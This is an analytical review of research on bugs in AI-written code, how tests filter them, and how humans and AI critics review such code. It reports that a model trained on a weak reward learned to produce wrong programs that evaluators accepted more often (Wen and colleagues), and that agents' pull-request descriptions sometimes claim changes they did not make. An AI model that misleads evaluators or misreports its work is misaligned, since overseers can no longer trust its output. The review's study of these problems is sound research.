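The updated version of *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) reviews 126 studies up to June 2026. Functional bugs, which make a program do the wrong thing, appear in 106 of the studies. Stability bugs, which cover crashes, slow code and code that is hard to maintain, appear in 75. Syntax errors, which break the rules of the programming language, appear in 61, and system bugs, such as running out of memory, appear in 37. These numbers do not show which bugs are most common, because a study that found one syntax error counts as much as a study that found a thousand.

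Many of the models are also out of date. Versions of GPT appear in 108 of the studies, and some are as old as GPT-2. Error rates from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest, because newer agents can run their code and correct it before anyone sees it.

*Kozuchi Agent* (2026) reports one such agent's results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. The agent writes a patch (a set of changed lines) for each problem, and hidden tests check whether it works. All but one of its 495 patches fitted cleanly into the existing code. The agent failed to solve 126 problems. In 115 of these, the patch fitted but did not fix the problem, and in six it broke something that had worked before.

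In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) used tools that check code without running it and found 484,366 issues in 302,600 commits (saved sets of changes) that AI assistants had written in real projects. Of these issues, 89.3 per cent were code smells, which are signs of poor style or design such as an unused variable. Such tools find only the patterns they have rules for, and no general rule would reveal that an online shop stores its prices in cents.

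### Why "logic error" is too broad

Gao and colleagues sort bugs by how they show up in the program, and studies report semantic or logic errors most often. Two bugs from the shop would both be of this type. If the function `highest` contained `p < largest` instead of `p > largest`, a reader could see the mistake on one line. When `check_out` passes dollars to a tax function that rounds for cents, the reader has to combine four facts from three files to see the mistake.

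Labels based on how an error gets past the tests also don't show whether a reviewer could have found it in the patch alone or would have needed to read other files. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to help write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. It describes two weaknesses in the original tests: coverage gaps, where the tests never run the code that a patch affects, and semantic blind spots, where the tests run that code but accept wrong behaviour.

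Some labels make an error sound harder to understand than it is. One of the memory bugs that Gao and colleagues describe is in a short function, written by an older model, that builds a list by calling itself with a larger number each time. The function has no stopping condition, so the program eventually runs out of memory. Although this affects the whole system, a reader can see the cause in five lines of code.

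*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) used a standard scheme whose category for problems between modules is not a reliable count of errors that cross files. In human-written Python, this category contained more than 250,000 warnings, but 202,259 of them flagged the use of names that programmers conventionally treat as private, which a tool can detect on one line. The scheme also has a category for timing errors, but only one of the Python rules belonged to it, and that rule produced 16 warnings, all in code from ChatGPT. Such a low number reflects the tool's limits and is little evidence of how many timing errors the code contained.

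### Five kinds of error

Errors can instead be grouped by how many facts a reader must combine to spot them and how widely the reader must search for those facts. The five groups below do not come from the research literature, and the number of facts given for each is a rough estimate.

Some errors are visible on one line, or nearly so. Liu and colleagues describe a case from librealsense, Intel's software for depth cameras, in which GitHub Copilot replaced a number with the name `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC` but never defined that name. The program failed when it reached the line. The error stayed in the project for more than three weeks, although a search for the name would have exposed it.

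Other code works until it receives an input that nobody planned for. One problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, a framework for building websites, and involves passing a database password to another program. The line in the first half of this example is from an agent's patch:

```
# the agent's patch
env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd

# the correct version
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)
```

The function that starts the other program accepts only text, so the faulty patch fails if someone enters the password as a number. The original test tried only the password "secret", and Yu and colleagues found 25 faulty patches that passed it. To see the error, a reviewer has to know that the password may be a number, that the patch passes it on unchanged, and that the receiving function needs text. A reviewer who has never learned that the function needs text will miss the error through a knowledge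 failure.

An error can also come from a wrong assumption about another file. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) reports 23 function calls with the wrong number of inputs in agent-written bug fixes that projects had accepted. To notice one, a reader must compare the call with the function's definition, which may be in a different file. A tool can also make that comparison, but it would help less with an error that Gao and colleagues cite from a study of smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. A lease gave its amounts in US dollars, but the generated program treated every amount as Ether, a cryptocurrency. Like the shop's tax bug, this error confuses units that look the same in the code.

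An agent's description of its own work can also mislead reviewers. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) examined pull requests whose descriptions did not match the code. In 45.4 per cent of them, the description included a change that the agent had not made. A reviewer who trusts such a description and doesn't open the file starts with a false belief about the code, so missing the resulting error is a knowledge failure.

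None of these studies separately counts errors that depend on earlier state. The closest figure comes from *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), which covers 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 projects fixed over 18 months. In 57 of them, the program failed to reset or restore some part of its state. The shop would have a bug like this if `charge` did not empty the basket and the customer's next order included the old items. All 2,457 bugs were already in the code in January 2025, whether people or AI had written it, so they are a baseline for ordinary software, not a count of AI errors.

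Finally, some errors depend on the order in which threads run. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes a system for finding security flaws. Its developers wrote more than 90 per cent of the code with help from language models. Several search strategies ran at the same time and wrote their results to the same file, so the system sometimes submitted the wrong result. A deadlock froze another part after a few hours. The developers don't say whether a person or a model wrote the faulty lines, but they found debugging harder because they knew the code less well than if they had written it themselves.

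Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence in *CONCUR*. They had 23 models write small concurrent Java programs for 115 textbook-based problems, then ran a model checker on every program that compiled. GPT-5 solved 89 on the first attempt. Its programs contained six data races and two deadlocks.

| Kind of error | Example | Facts to combine | Where a reader may have to look | Would one missing fact expose it? |
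|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible on one line | The undefined name in librealsense | 1 or 2 | The line, plus a search for a name | Yes |
| Unhandled input | The password that is a number | 2 or 3 | Every kind of input the code could receive | Often, unless the reader knows the fact but doesn't think of the case |
| Wrong assumption about another file | The call with the wrong number of inputs | 2 to 4 | Every function that the code calls or that calls it | Yes, if the reader has not opened the other file |
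| Dependence on earlier state | The basket that keeps old items | 3 or more | Every line that can change the state, and the order of events | Rarely |
| Dependence on thread order | The strategies that share a file | 3 or more | Every step in one thread that could affect another | Rarely |

The number of facts a reader must combine grows slowly down the table, but the search space grows quickly. Invented packages, misused library functions and many security flaws would mostly belong near the top, because one fact from the documentation often exposes them.

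The available figures on frequency measure different things:

| Kind of error | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Visible on one line | Depending on the assistant, 7.5 to 14.8% of AI-written commits added an issue that a tool could detect | Liu and colleagues |
| Unhandled input | 27% of the bugs that maintainers fixed | Paina and colleagues |
| Wrong assumption about another file | 23 calls with the wrong number of inputs | *Beyond Bug Fixes* |
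| Dependence on earlier state | 2.3% of the bugs that maintainers fixed | Paina and colleagues |
| Dependence on thread order | 6 data races and 2 deadlocks in GPT-5's answers to 115 problems | Huang and colleagues |

These figures cannot be ranked against one another. Most of the issues in the first row are code smells, not bugs. The 27 per cent combines missing code for a supported type of input (18 per cent) with unhandled special values (9 per cent), and it may include bugs that cross files. The rows on other files and earlier state each cover one narrow type of error. When Paina and colleagues checked 100 of their bugs by hand, they rejected 12, so their percentages are approximate.

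### Is AI-written code easier to check?

Cotroneo and colleagues found that AI-written code is simpler than human code, which should make it easier to review. They took more than 500,000 functions from human projects and had three models write versions from the functions' descriptions. In Python, the human functions averaged 12.7 lines, and the three models' averages ranged from 4.5 to 6.9. Average cyclomatic complexity was 3.97 for the human functions and between 1.84 and 2.47 for the models' versions. The results for Java were similar.

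The models, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, are all old now. They received only a description and the first line of each function, whereas the human programmers had to make their code work inside a project. A function can be short because it leaves something out, and Cotroneo and colleagues warn that simpler code may handle errors and edge cases less well. The function `highest`, for example, crashes on an empty list. Adding a check would make it longer and add a path, so the faulty version is simpler by both measures. Cyclomatic complexity was also a poor guide to difficulty in the brain-scanning study by Peitek and colleagues.

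More recent work suggests that AI-written changes to real projects are often small too. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that developers used AI mainly for small, local changes. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) reports that agents' patches are typically small and rarely alter many places at once. Baum and colleagues' experiment with swapped inputs showed that a small change gives the reviewer less to search. But a small change can also mean that the agent fixed one place and overlooked the others. If the shop switched all its prices from cents to dollars, a patch that changed only `catalogue.py` would be easy to read, but it would be wrong because the other code that uses prices would still expect cents.

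*OmniCode* (2026) attributes many of one agent's failures to weak reasoning across files and difficulty following errors through chains of calls. That agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, so current agents may do better.

Short functions can also move complexity from inside functions to the connections between them. A program of 10,000 lines might consist of 500 functions of 20 lines or 1,000 functions of ten lines. The shorter functions are easier to read one at a time, but the number of possible pairs of functions rises from 124,750 to 499,500. Most pairs never affect each other, so this exaggerates the extra work, but a reader clearly can't tell much about a whole program from its average function length. Liu and colleagues mention a project to which Claude added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks.

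The opposite claim is that errors in AI-written code are hard to see because the lines look plausible. The Django patch is an example, since `env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd` looks correct. In a survey that Gao and colleagues cite, 34 practitioners and researchers said that syntax errors in AI-written code were the easiest to fix. Misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases were hard to diagnose. These harder errors resembled those human developers make, which suggests that plausible mistakes are not unique to AI.

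If AI-written code hid many more errors than human code, it should need more repairs later. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found no sign of this in more than 60 million bug fixes. AI agents made the last change to a file before a fix less often than their share of all changes would predict. Developers undid changes by the agent Claude Code 32 per cent less often than human changes, but undid those by another agent, OpenHands, 34 per cent more often. However, *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* found that code written with AI was slightly more likely to need a later fix and took longer to stabilise.

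Counting fixes in the same file works poorly for errors that involve several files. Suppose an agent adds the `/ 100` to `checkout.py`, and a programmer later repairs the tax bug by changing `tax.py`. The agent did not make the previous change to `tax.py`, so this method would not connect the agent with the bug.

Both claims can be true, because a program can have functions that are easy to read and still have mistakes in how those functions fit together. The evidence that AI-written functions are simpler comes from old models, and there is hardly any direct evidence on how many of the remaining mistakes lie between functions.

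### What tests leave for the reviewer

Reviewers could face a harder mix of errors even if AI models made exactly the same mistakes as people. An agent can run the tests and correct its code until they pass, which removes the errors that tests catch and leaves the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's first version contains 80 local errors and 20 delocalized defects, and that this process removes 90 per cent of the local errors and 30 per cent of the delocalized ones. Reviewers would then face 8 local errors and 14 delocalized ones.

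| | Local errors | Delocalized defects | Delocalized share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Removed by tests | 72 | 6 | |
| Left for the reviewer | 8 | 14 | 64% |

The code has improved a great deal, and even the number of delocalized defects has fallen from 20 to 14. But the remaining errors are harder to find on average. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of local errors and 30 per cent of delocalized defects would find 54 of the original 100 errors, but only about nine of the 22 left after the tests, or 41 per cent. Fewer errors get through in total, but the same reviewer misses a larger proportion of those present.

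The proportion of remaining defects that are delocalized depends on how much more likely a delocalized defect is to survive the tests than a local error. In this example, the chances are 70 per cent and 10 per cent, so the ratio of delocalized defects to local errors rises sevenfold, from 1:4 to 7:4. Delocalized defects then make up 64 per cent of the total, up from 20 per cent. If tests removed 60 per cent of the delocalized defects instead of 30 per cent, half of the remaining defects would be delocalized. If tests removed 90 per cent of both kinds, the share would stay at 20 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to human programmers who run tests, but an agent can repeat the cycle many times in a few minutes.

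AI-written code can pass its tests and still be wrong. Yu and colleagues ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents. All the patches had passed the original tests, but 2,184 of them, or about 20 per cent, failed the stronger ones. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent. An earlier study, cited in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, found that only 7.8 per cent of passing patches were wrong, but it used only the tests that the projects already had. *EviACT* (2026) reports a manual check of 100 patches from another agent, all of which had passed their tests. Of these, 78 were correct, 12 did not solve the problem in general, and the researchers could not decide about the other 10. Some of the 12 handled only the branch of the code that the tests ran.

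These results don't show that the surviving errors are mostly delocalized. The Django error involves a single line and an unhandled input. Yu and colleagues also limited part of their search to the function or class that each patch changed, so they may have missed errors that depend on distant code.

The concurrent programs in Huang and colleagues' study allow a partial comparison, with compilation as the filter instead of tests. Llama 3.3, a weaker model, made 41 compilation errors and nine data races, with no deadlocks. GPT-5 made only two compilation errors but eight thread-order errors. Of these errors, 18 per cent of Llama's and 80 per cent of GPT-5's depend on thread order. The true difference is probably smaller, because nobody checked thread order in programs that did not compile, and Llama had many more of those.

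An important weakness of the filtering argument is that a test can detect an error without finding its cause. For example, a test that buys a mug and expects a total of 14.88 will catch the shop's tax bug. Separate tests of `check_out` and `add_tax` could both pass, so the bug may go unnoticed unless a test runs the parts together. Paina and colleagues found that 74.3 per cent of the bugs that maintainers fixed needed only a particular input to appear, with no special equipment or timing.

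Tests may therefore miss errors more because they are rare than because they are delocalized. Suppose that ten of the 20 delocalized defects appear on every run and the other ten appear only in an unusual state or thread order. If tests remove 90 per cent of the first ten and of the 80 local errors, but only 10 per cent of the rare defects, then eight local errors and ten delocalized defects remain. The delocalized share rises from 20 to 56 per cent, but nine of the ten remaining delocalized defects are rare.

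A team may also have an AI agent check the code before a person does. Paina and colleagues asked agents to find bugs in the 20 projects, and the best agent found only 20.8 per cent of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. Wrong calculations and comparisons made up 18.5 per cent of the agents' reports but 9.9 per cent of the maintainers' fixes. Missing code to handle a supported type of input made up 7.7 per cent of the reports but 18 per cent of the fixes. This suggests that errors of omission could also make up a larger share of the bugs that remain after AI review. The same may not be true of every difficult kind of error, because missing state resets were more common among the reports (4.9 per cent) than among the fixes (2.3 per cent).

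### Data that could test the argument

To test the filtering argument, researchers would need to save agents' code before the first test run and find as many of its errors as possible by other means. Two people could then independently record the smallest set of lines a reader needs to see each error, without knowing whether the tests caught it. A clearly lower removal rate for errors whose lines are far apart would support the argument, while similar rates would count against it. The researchers should also record how rarely each error appears, since errors with distant lines may often be rare too, and repeat the process with human-written code to see whether AI makes a difference.

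Researchers could start with the 2,184 patches that Yu and colleagues rejected, labeling them in this way and comparing them with patches that had failed the original tests. However, these are mostly small fixes to well-known projects, so the results might not apply to an agent that builds a large program from scratch.

Records of rejected pull requests would be less useful. In a sample of 353 rejected pull requests from agents, *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found a visible technical failure in only 126. Another 110 were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work, and 117 had no recorded reason. Bug reports for finished software include only the errors that someone noticed. Delocalized defects that cause rare failures are the least likely to appear in them, so a low count of such defects would not refute the argument.

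## How well people judge AI-written programs

When tests miss an error in AI-written code, a person may still catch it. Few experiments have measured how often people do, and the best-known one is from 2024. Most newer studies measure how long people look at code or how hard they concentrate, not which errors they find.

### A model trained on what people approve

AI companies often train language models by having people rate their answers, then making the models more likely to produce answers like the highly rated ones. If the raters sometimes approve wrong answers, a model can improve its ratings without getting more answers right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens, using reading-comprehension questions and programming problems.

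Each programming problem came with a description and an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. The researchers did not have enough human ratings of programs to train the model on, so they instead rewarded it whenever its program passed the problem's two simplest tests. They chose this reward because people who judged programs in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 tests for each one, with simple inputs. The reward agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as the verdicts agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63, respectively).

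Ten students with Python experience then judged solutions the model wrote for 250 problems before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. They never saw the same problem twice and did not know which version of the model had written each program.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators gave the wrong verdict | 31.3% | 45.7% |
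| Evaluators accepted a wrong program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of programs that the evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after the training, although the share of correct programs hardly changed. The second row covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder problems cannot explain the increase. Nine of the ten evaluators made more mistakes with the trained model. With so few people, though, the difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.049).

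Wen and colleagues also trained a model that was rewarded for passing all the tests. Its programs became more correct, and evaluators accepted its wrong programs far less often than those of the model trained on two tests. The weak reward therefore seems to have caused most of the problem.

### Why the wrong programs looked right

Before the training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterwards they often passed every one, usually three to five. In one example, a program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the problem's full set. If those four had been a random sample of the full set, the program would have had about a 0.5 per cent chance (0.268⁴) of passing them all. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, but it suggests that the evaluator's tests were much easier than those in the full set.

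One of the problems shows how a wrong program can pass several sensible tests. People are queuing for cinema tickets that cost 25 roubles, and each has a single note worth 25, 50 or 100. The clerk starts with no money and has to serve them in order. The program must say whether the clerk can give everyone the right change. Here is an invented wrong solution:

```
def can_serve(queue):
    small = 0
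    for note in queue:
        if note == 25:
            small = small + 1
        elif note == 50:
            small = small - 1
        else:
            small = small - 3
        if small < 0:
            return False
    return True
```

The variable `small` counts the clerk's 25-rouble notes. A customer who pays with 100 needs 75 in change, and the program always gives three 25s, although a 50 and a 25 would do. It therefore wrongly returns `False` for the queue 25, 25, 50, 100. But it is right for all 39 possible queues of up to three people, and wrong for only two of the 81 queues of four. An evaluator who tried five random queues of four people would have about an 88 per cent chance of seeing no failure.

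Wen and colleagues think the trained model's programs were also harder to read. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions (small functions that each do part of the work) and higher cyclomatic complexity. In one case, the untrained model put a check in a separate function, where evaluators could easily find the mistake. The trained model's solution used nested loops and conditions with no helper function. Evaluators struggled to follow code like this, so they relied more on their tests, which the code passed.

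The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first. The evaluator rejected the untrained model's solution to the ticket problem because it looked back two places in the queue without checking that anyone had been there. The trained model's solution had no such obvious weakness and passed five tests, and the evaluator wrongly accepted it.

The experiment did not separate these explanations. The researchers would have needed to show people the same error in both a tidy and a tangled program to find out how much readability mattered.

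### Depth failure, weak tests or lack of time

An evaluator who accepted the invented ticket program would have had all the relevant facts, since the problem and the program were on the screen and everyone knows that 50 and 25 make 75. If a colleague suggested the queue 25, 25, 50, 100, the evaluator would probably see the mistake at once. Missing it is therefore a depth failure, but a larger set of tests would have exposed the mistake without anyone having to reason about the code.

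Evaluators also had little time. They spent an average of 558 of the 600 seconds allowed on each of the trained model's programs, and 540 on each of the untrained model's. They also wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs, so they do not seem to have put less effort into checking them. But many may have had to give a verdict before they had finished checking. Some may also have missed errors because the problem required an algorithm they had never learned.

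The 47.9 per cent is therefore not a rate of depth failures. Giving some evaluators an hour would show how much the time limit contributed to it. Giving others an input that makes the program fail, without telling them so, would show how much of it came from not thinking of the right test.

The model also needn't have learned anything about people to produce this result. Rewarding it for passing simple tests removes errors that simple tests can detect, and the evaluators happened to write similar tests. An agent that reruns a project's tests until they pass filters its errors in much the same way. The percentages probably don't apply to current agents, because the experiment used a small, old model (DeepSeek-Coder-7B) and textbook-style problems.

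### Reading code that carries an AI label

Knowing that an AI model wrote code can change how people read it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all the code before October 2021, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. The same passage had the label for some participants and not others.

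Participants looked at passages for longer when they had the label. The difference was about 15 seconds, or 60 per cent, for one 25-line passage, and negligible for very short ones. But the label did not change how far their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers treat as a measure of thoroughness because people who read closely make short jumps. Many participants said they reviewed AI-written code more thoroughly, but they seem to have spent longer without reading more closely.

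Participants may have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt, which the label included. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, either as a requirement to check the code against or as an explanation of the code.

The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not count how many each person found, so the experiment measured only effort. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, so a label might help. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Tang and colleagues that gives this some support. Developers who knew that a language model had written the code checked it better but had a higher mental workload.

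### Reading code with a chatbot's help

Readers can also ask an AI model to explain code. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 computer science students read six Java programs of about 30 to 70 lines, three with a chatbot and three without. Every three to five seconds, a small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated, and the student had to press a button. People respond more slowly when another task takes up more of their attention.

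Students' reaction times were 11.2 per cent longer when they had help from an AI chatbot, but they did not rate these tasks as significantly more demanding. When they later answered questions about the code without the chatbot, their reaction times were still 6.9 per cent longer if they had used it while reading.

The chatbot may have added to the load by giving readers a second text to follow and compare with the code. But about a quarter of the students read the explanation instead of the code, and one reported missing vital information as a result.

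Students answered an average of 3.22 of the four questions correctly with AI help and 3.23 without it. These scores show no benefit for comprehension, but they can't rule one out because the questions were too easy, with about half of all quizzes receiving full marks. White and colleagues did not ask anyone to find defects.

Burelli and colleagues found what looks like the opposite when students wrote programs with and without AI help. Brain activity in the first task and blinking in the second suggested that students were less engaged when they had help. Neither signal showed the difference in both tasks, so this evidence is weak. Both results could be right, because an assistant that writes code saves the programmer some of the work of composing it, while one that explains existing code gives the reader something extra to check.

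### When reviewers have twice as much to read

Participants in these experiments could give their full attention to a few short programs, but at work, AI may increase the number of changes waiting for review. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 of the company's pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

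The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company increasingly relied on AI tools to review code:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
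| A review by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may read a pull request carefully and still approve it without comment, so these figures don't prove that people checked less. But the median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so reviewing as carefully as before would have taken much more time.

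Despite this, the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that many defects and maintenance problems don't lead to a revert. A revert happens only if someone notices the error, finds the change that caused it, and decides to undo that change instead of repairing the code. An error that depends on a rare combination of events may not appear for months.

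The revert rate would hardly change if reviewers missed twice as many deep errors. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 pull requests are reverts of obvious mistakes, and that reviewers also miss five deep errors. If one deep error in ten shows up during the study, and programmers revert half of those, the five errors add an average of 0.25 reverts. Ten missed errors would add 0.5, raising the revert rate from 2.025 to 2.05 per cent.

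The share of reverts can also fall while their number grows. In the researchers' model, reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while total pull requests rose 1.8-fold. The researchers also looked for bug fixes by the same author within 14 days of an AI-written change and found no sign of a problem. This check misses errors that take longer to appear or that someone else fixes.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that human review of pull requests from AI agents became more common in the public GitHub projects it studied. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, this share had fallen close to the roughly 14 per cent usual for human-written ones.

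Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' code gets more independent review than human code if the developer who asked the agent to write it counts as a reviewer, and less if that developer counts as the author. For 40.1 per cent of the agents' pull requests, that developer was the only person who examined the code. The corresponding figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5 per cent.

### AI critics and false alarms

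An AI model can also act as a critic, which reads code and describes suspected bugs for a person to check. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic trained at OpenAI. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function meant to open files only from the folder `/safedir`. The function checked whether the file's location started with that name, and CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass. A reviewer has to think of such a folder to find this error, but only has to notice that `/safedir2` starts with `/safedir` to check the warning.

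A good warning could help even more with a bug spread over several files. For the shop's empty receipt bug, a critic might write that `charge` empties the basket before `send_receipt` reads it. The reviewer would still have to confirm that both functions receive the same basket, but would no longer have to search for the facts that together explain the bug.

McAleese and colleagues tested their critic, CriticGPT, by paying contractors to add subtle bugs to programs that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience with Python, then reviewed the programs, taking a median of about 50 minutes for each. They could run the code and look things up. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did.

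After reading the contractors' reviews, the researchers attributed most of the missed bugs to three causes. They thought short reviews mattered most, followed by a lack of knowledge, such as of a particular library, and then by the difficulty of the bugs. They did not test this ranking with an experiment. Depth failures could be part of the third cause, and some of the short reviews may have come from people who looked hard and found nothing.

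Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer bugs that did not exist. False alarms are a problem because a critic that comments on more things tends to find more real bugs but also to invent more. Some invented figures show how much depends on the reviewer's reaction:

| | Bugs found, out of 10 in 100 changes |
|---|---|
| Reviewers work without a critic | 3 |
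| Reviewers check every warning and keep looking for other bugs | 6 |
| Reviewers dismiss half the correct warnings and stop looking elsewhere | 3 |

In this example, the critic warns about six of the ten bugs but also raises 18 false alarms, so only a quarter of its warnings are right. In the second row, reviewers confirm five of the six correct warnings and find one more bug themselves. In the third row, reviewers have grown used to false alarms and assume that code without a warning is safe, so the critic no longer helps them.

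There is little evidence on how reviewers use such warnings in practice. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, cite a study in which reviewers with AI help reported more minor issues but did not report a greater number of serious defects. Kamalı and colleagues suggest that AI help can draw attention towards easier problems. The warnings are also incomplete, since even the best agent in the study by Paina and colleagues missed most of the bugs that maintainers later fixed.

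### Blind spots that models share

A critic can also miss a bug for lack of knowledge. Zietsman (2026) planted one bug in each of 15 short Python functions, in three sets of five, and had AI models review every function five times. The first set had boundary errors, such as failing on the last page of a list or in a century year that is not a leap year. Anthropic's model Claude caught all five in every run.

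The other functions broke conventions from particular industries, and the reviewing models had no document with the rules. In the second set, Claude caught three of the five bugs every time and a fourth in four of five runs. It never caught the fifth, which was the use of the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known values. Each time, it warned about the order of the data and declared the function correct.

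Four AI tools reviewed the third set. The table shows in how many of the five runs each of them caught the bug:

| Rule that the function broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| When the gas industry's day begins | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical codes can be the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| How to check a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
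| How to calculate an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The first function swapped the fuel reserves for jets and piston aircraft, which should be 30 and 45 minutes respectively. In all five runs, Claude confidently gave the swapped figures as the official rule. A reviewer who did not know the rule might have trusted this and approved the code. Gemini gave the correct rule, so a second model can help, but no combination of these four models would have caught the error in the medical codes.

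The models seem to have missed these bugs because they didn't know the conventions. An early version of the second set stated the conventions in code comments, which Zietsman removed because they let the model check the code against the rule. Someone who works in the industry might spot the same bug immediately, but a programmer from another field could miss it as the models did. A written rule, or a test based on it, would help both that programmer and the models.

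The study is small, and Zietsman, its only author, chose the bugs to test his hypothesis. Two of the four tools used Claude models, so some shared blind spots were likely. Each function was also short and separate from the others, so the results do not show whether a critic can find errors that depend on several files.

### Whether evaluators had all the relevant knowledge

To measure depth failures, an experiment has to confirm that people know every relevant fact and then count the errors they still miss. None of these studies did both:

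| Study | What it measured | Relevant knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Wrong programs that people accepted | People had the full problem and program, but may not have known the algorithm |
| McAleese and colleagues | Planted bugs that people and models found | Some people lacked knowledge of libraries or the subject |
| Khojah and colleagues | Viewing time and eye movements | The files were self-contained, but nobody tested what people knew |
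| White and colleagues | Reaction time, perceived workload and comprehension | The programs used only familiar features of Java |
| He and colleagues | Review activity, reverts and later fixes | Unknown |
| Zietsman | Planted bugs that models found | The study deliberately withheld the rules |

Wen and colleagues came closest to testing evaluators who had the relevant facts, because their programs did not depend on other files or on an unwritten company rule. Questioning evaluators after each wrong verdict, for example about the ways to give 75 roubles in change, would have shown which of them had those facts.
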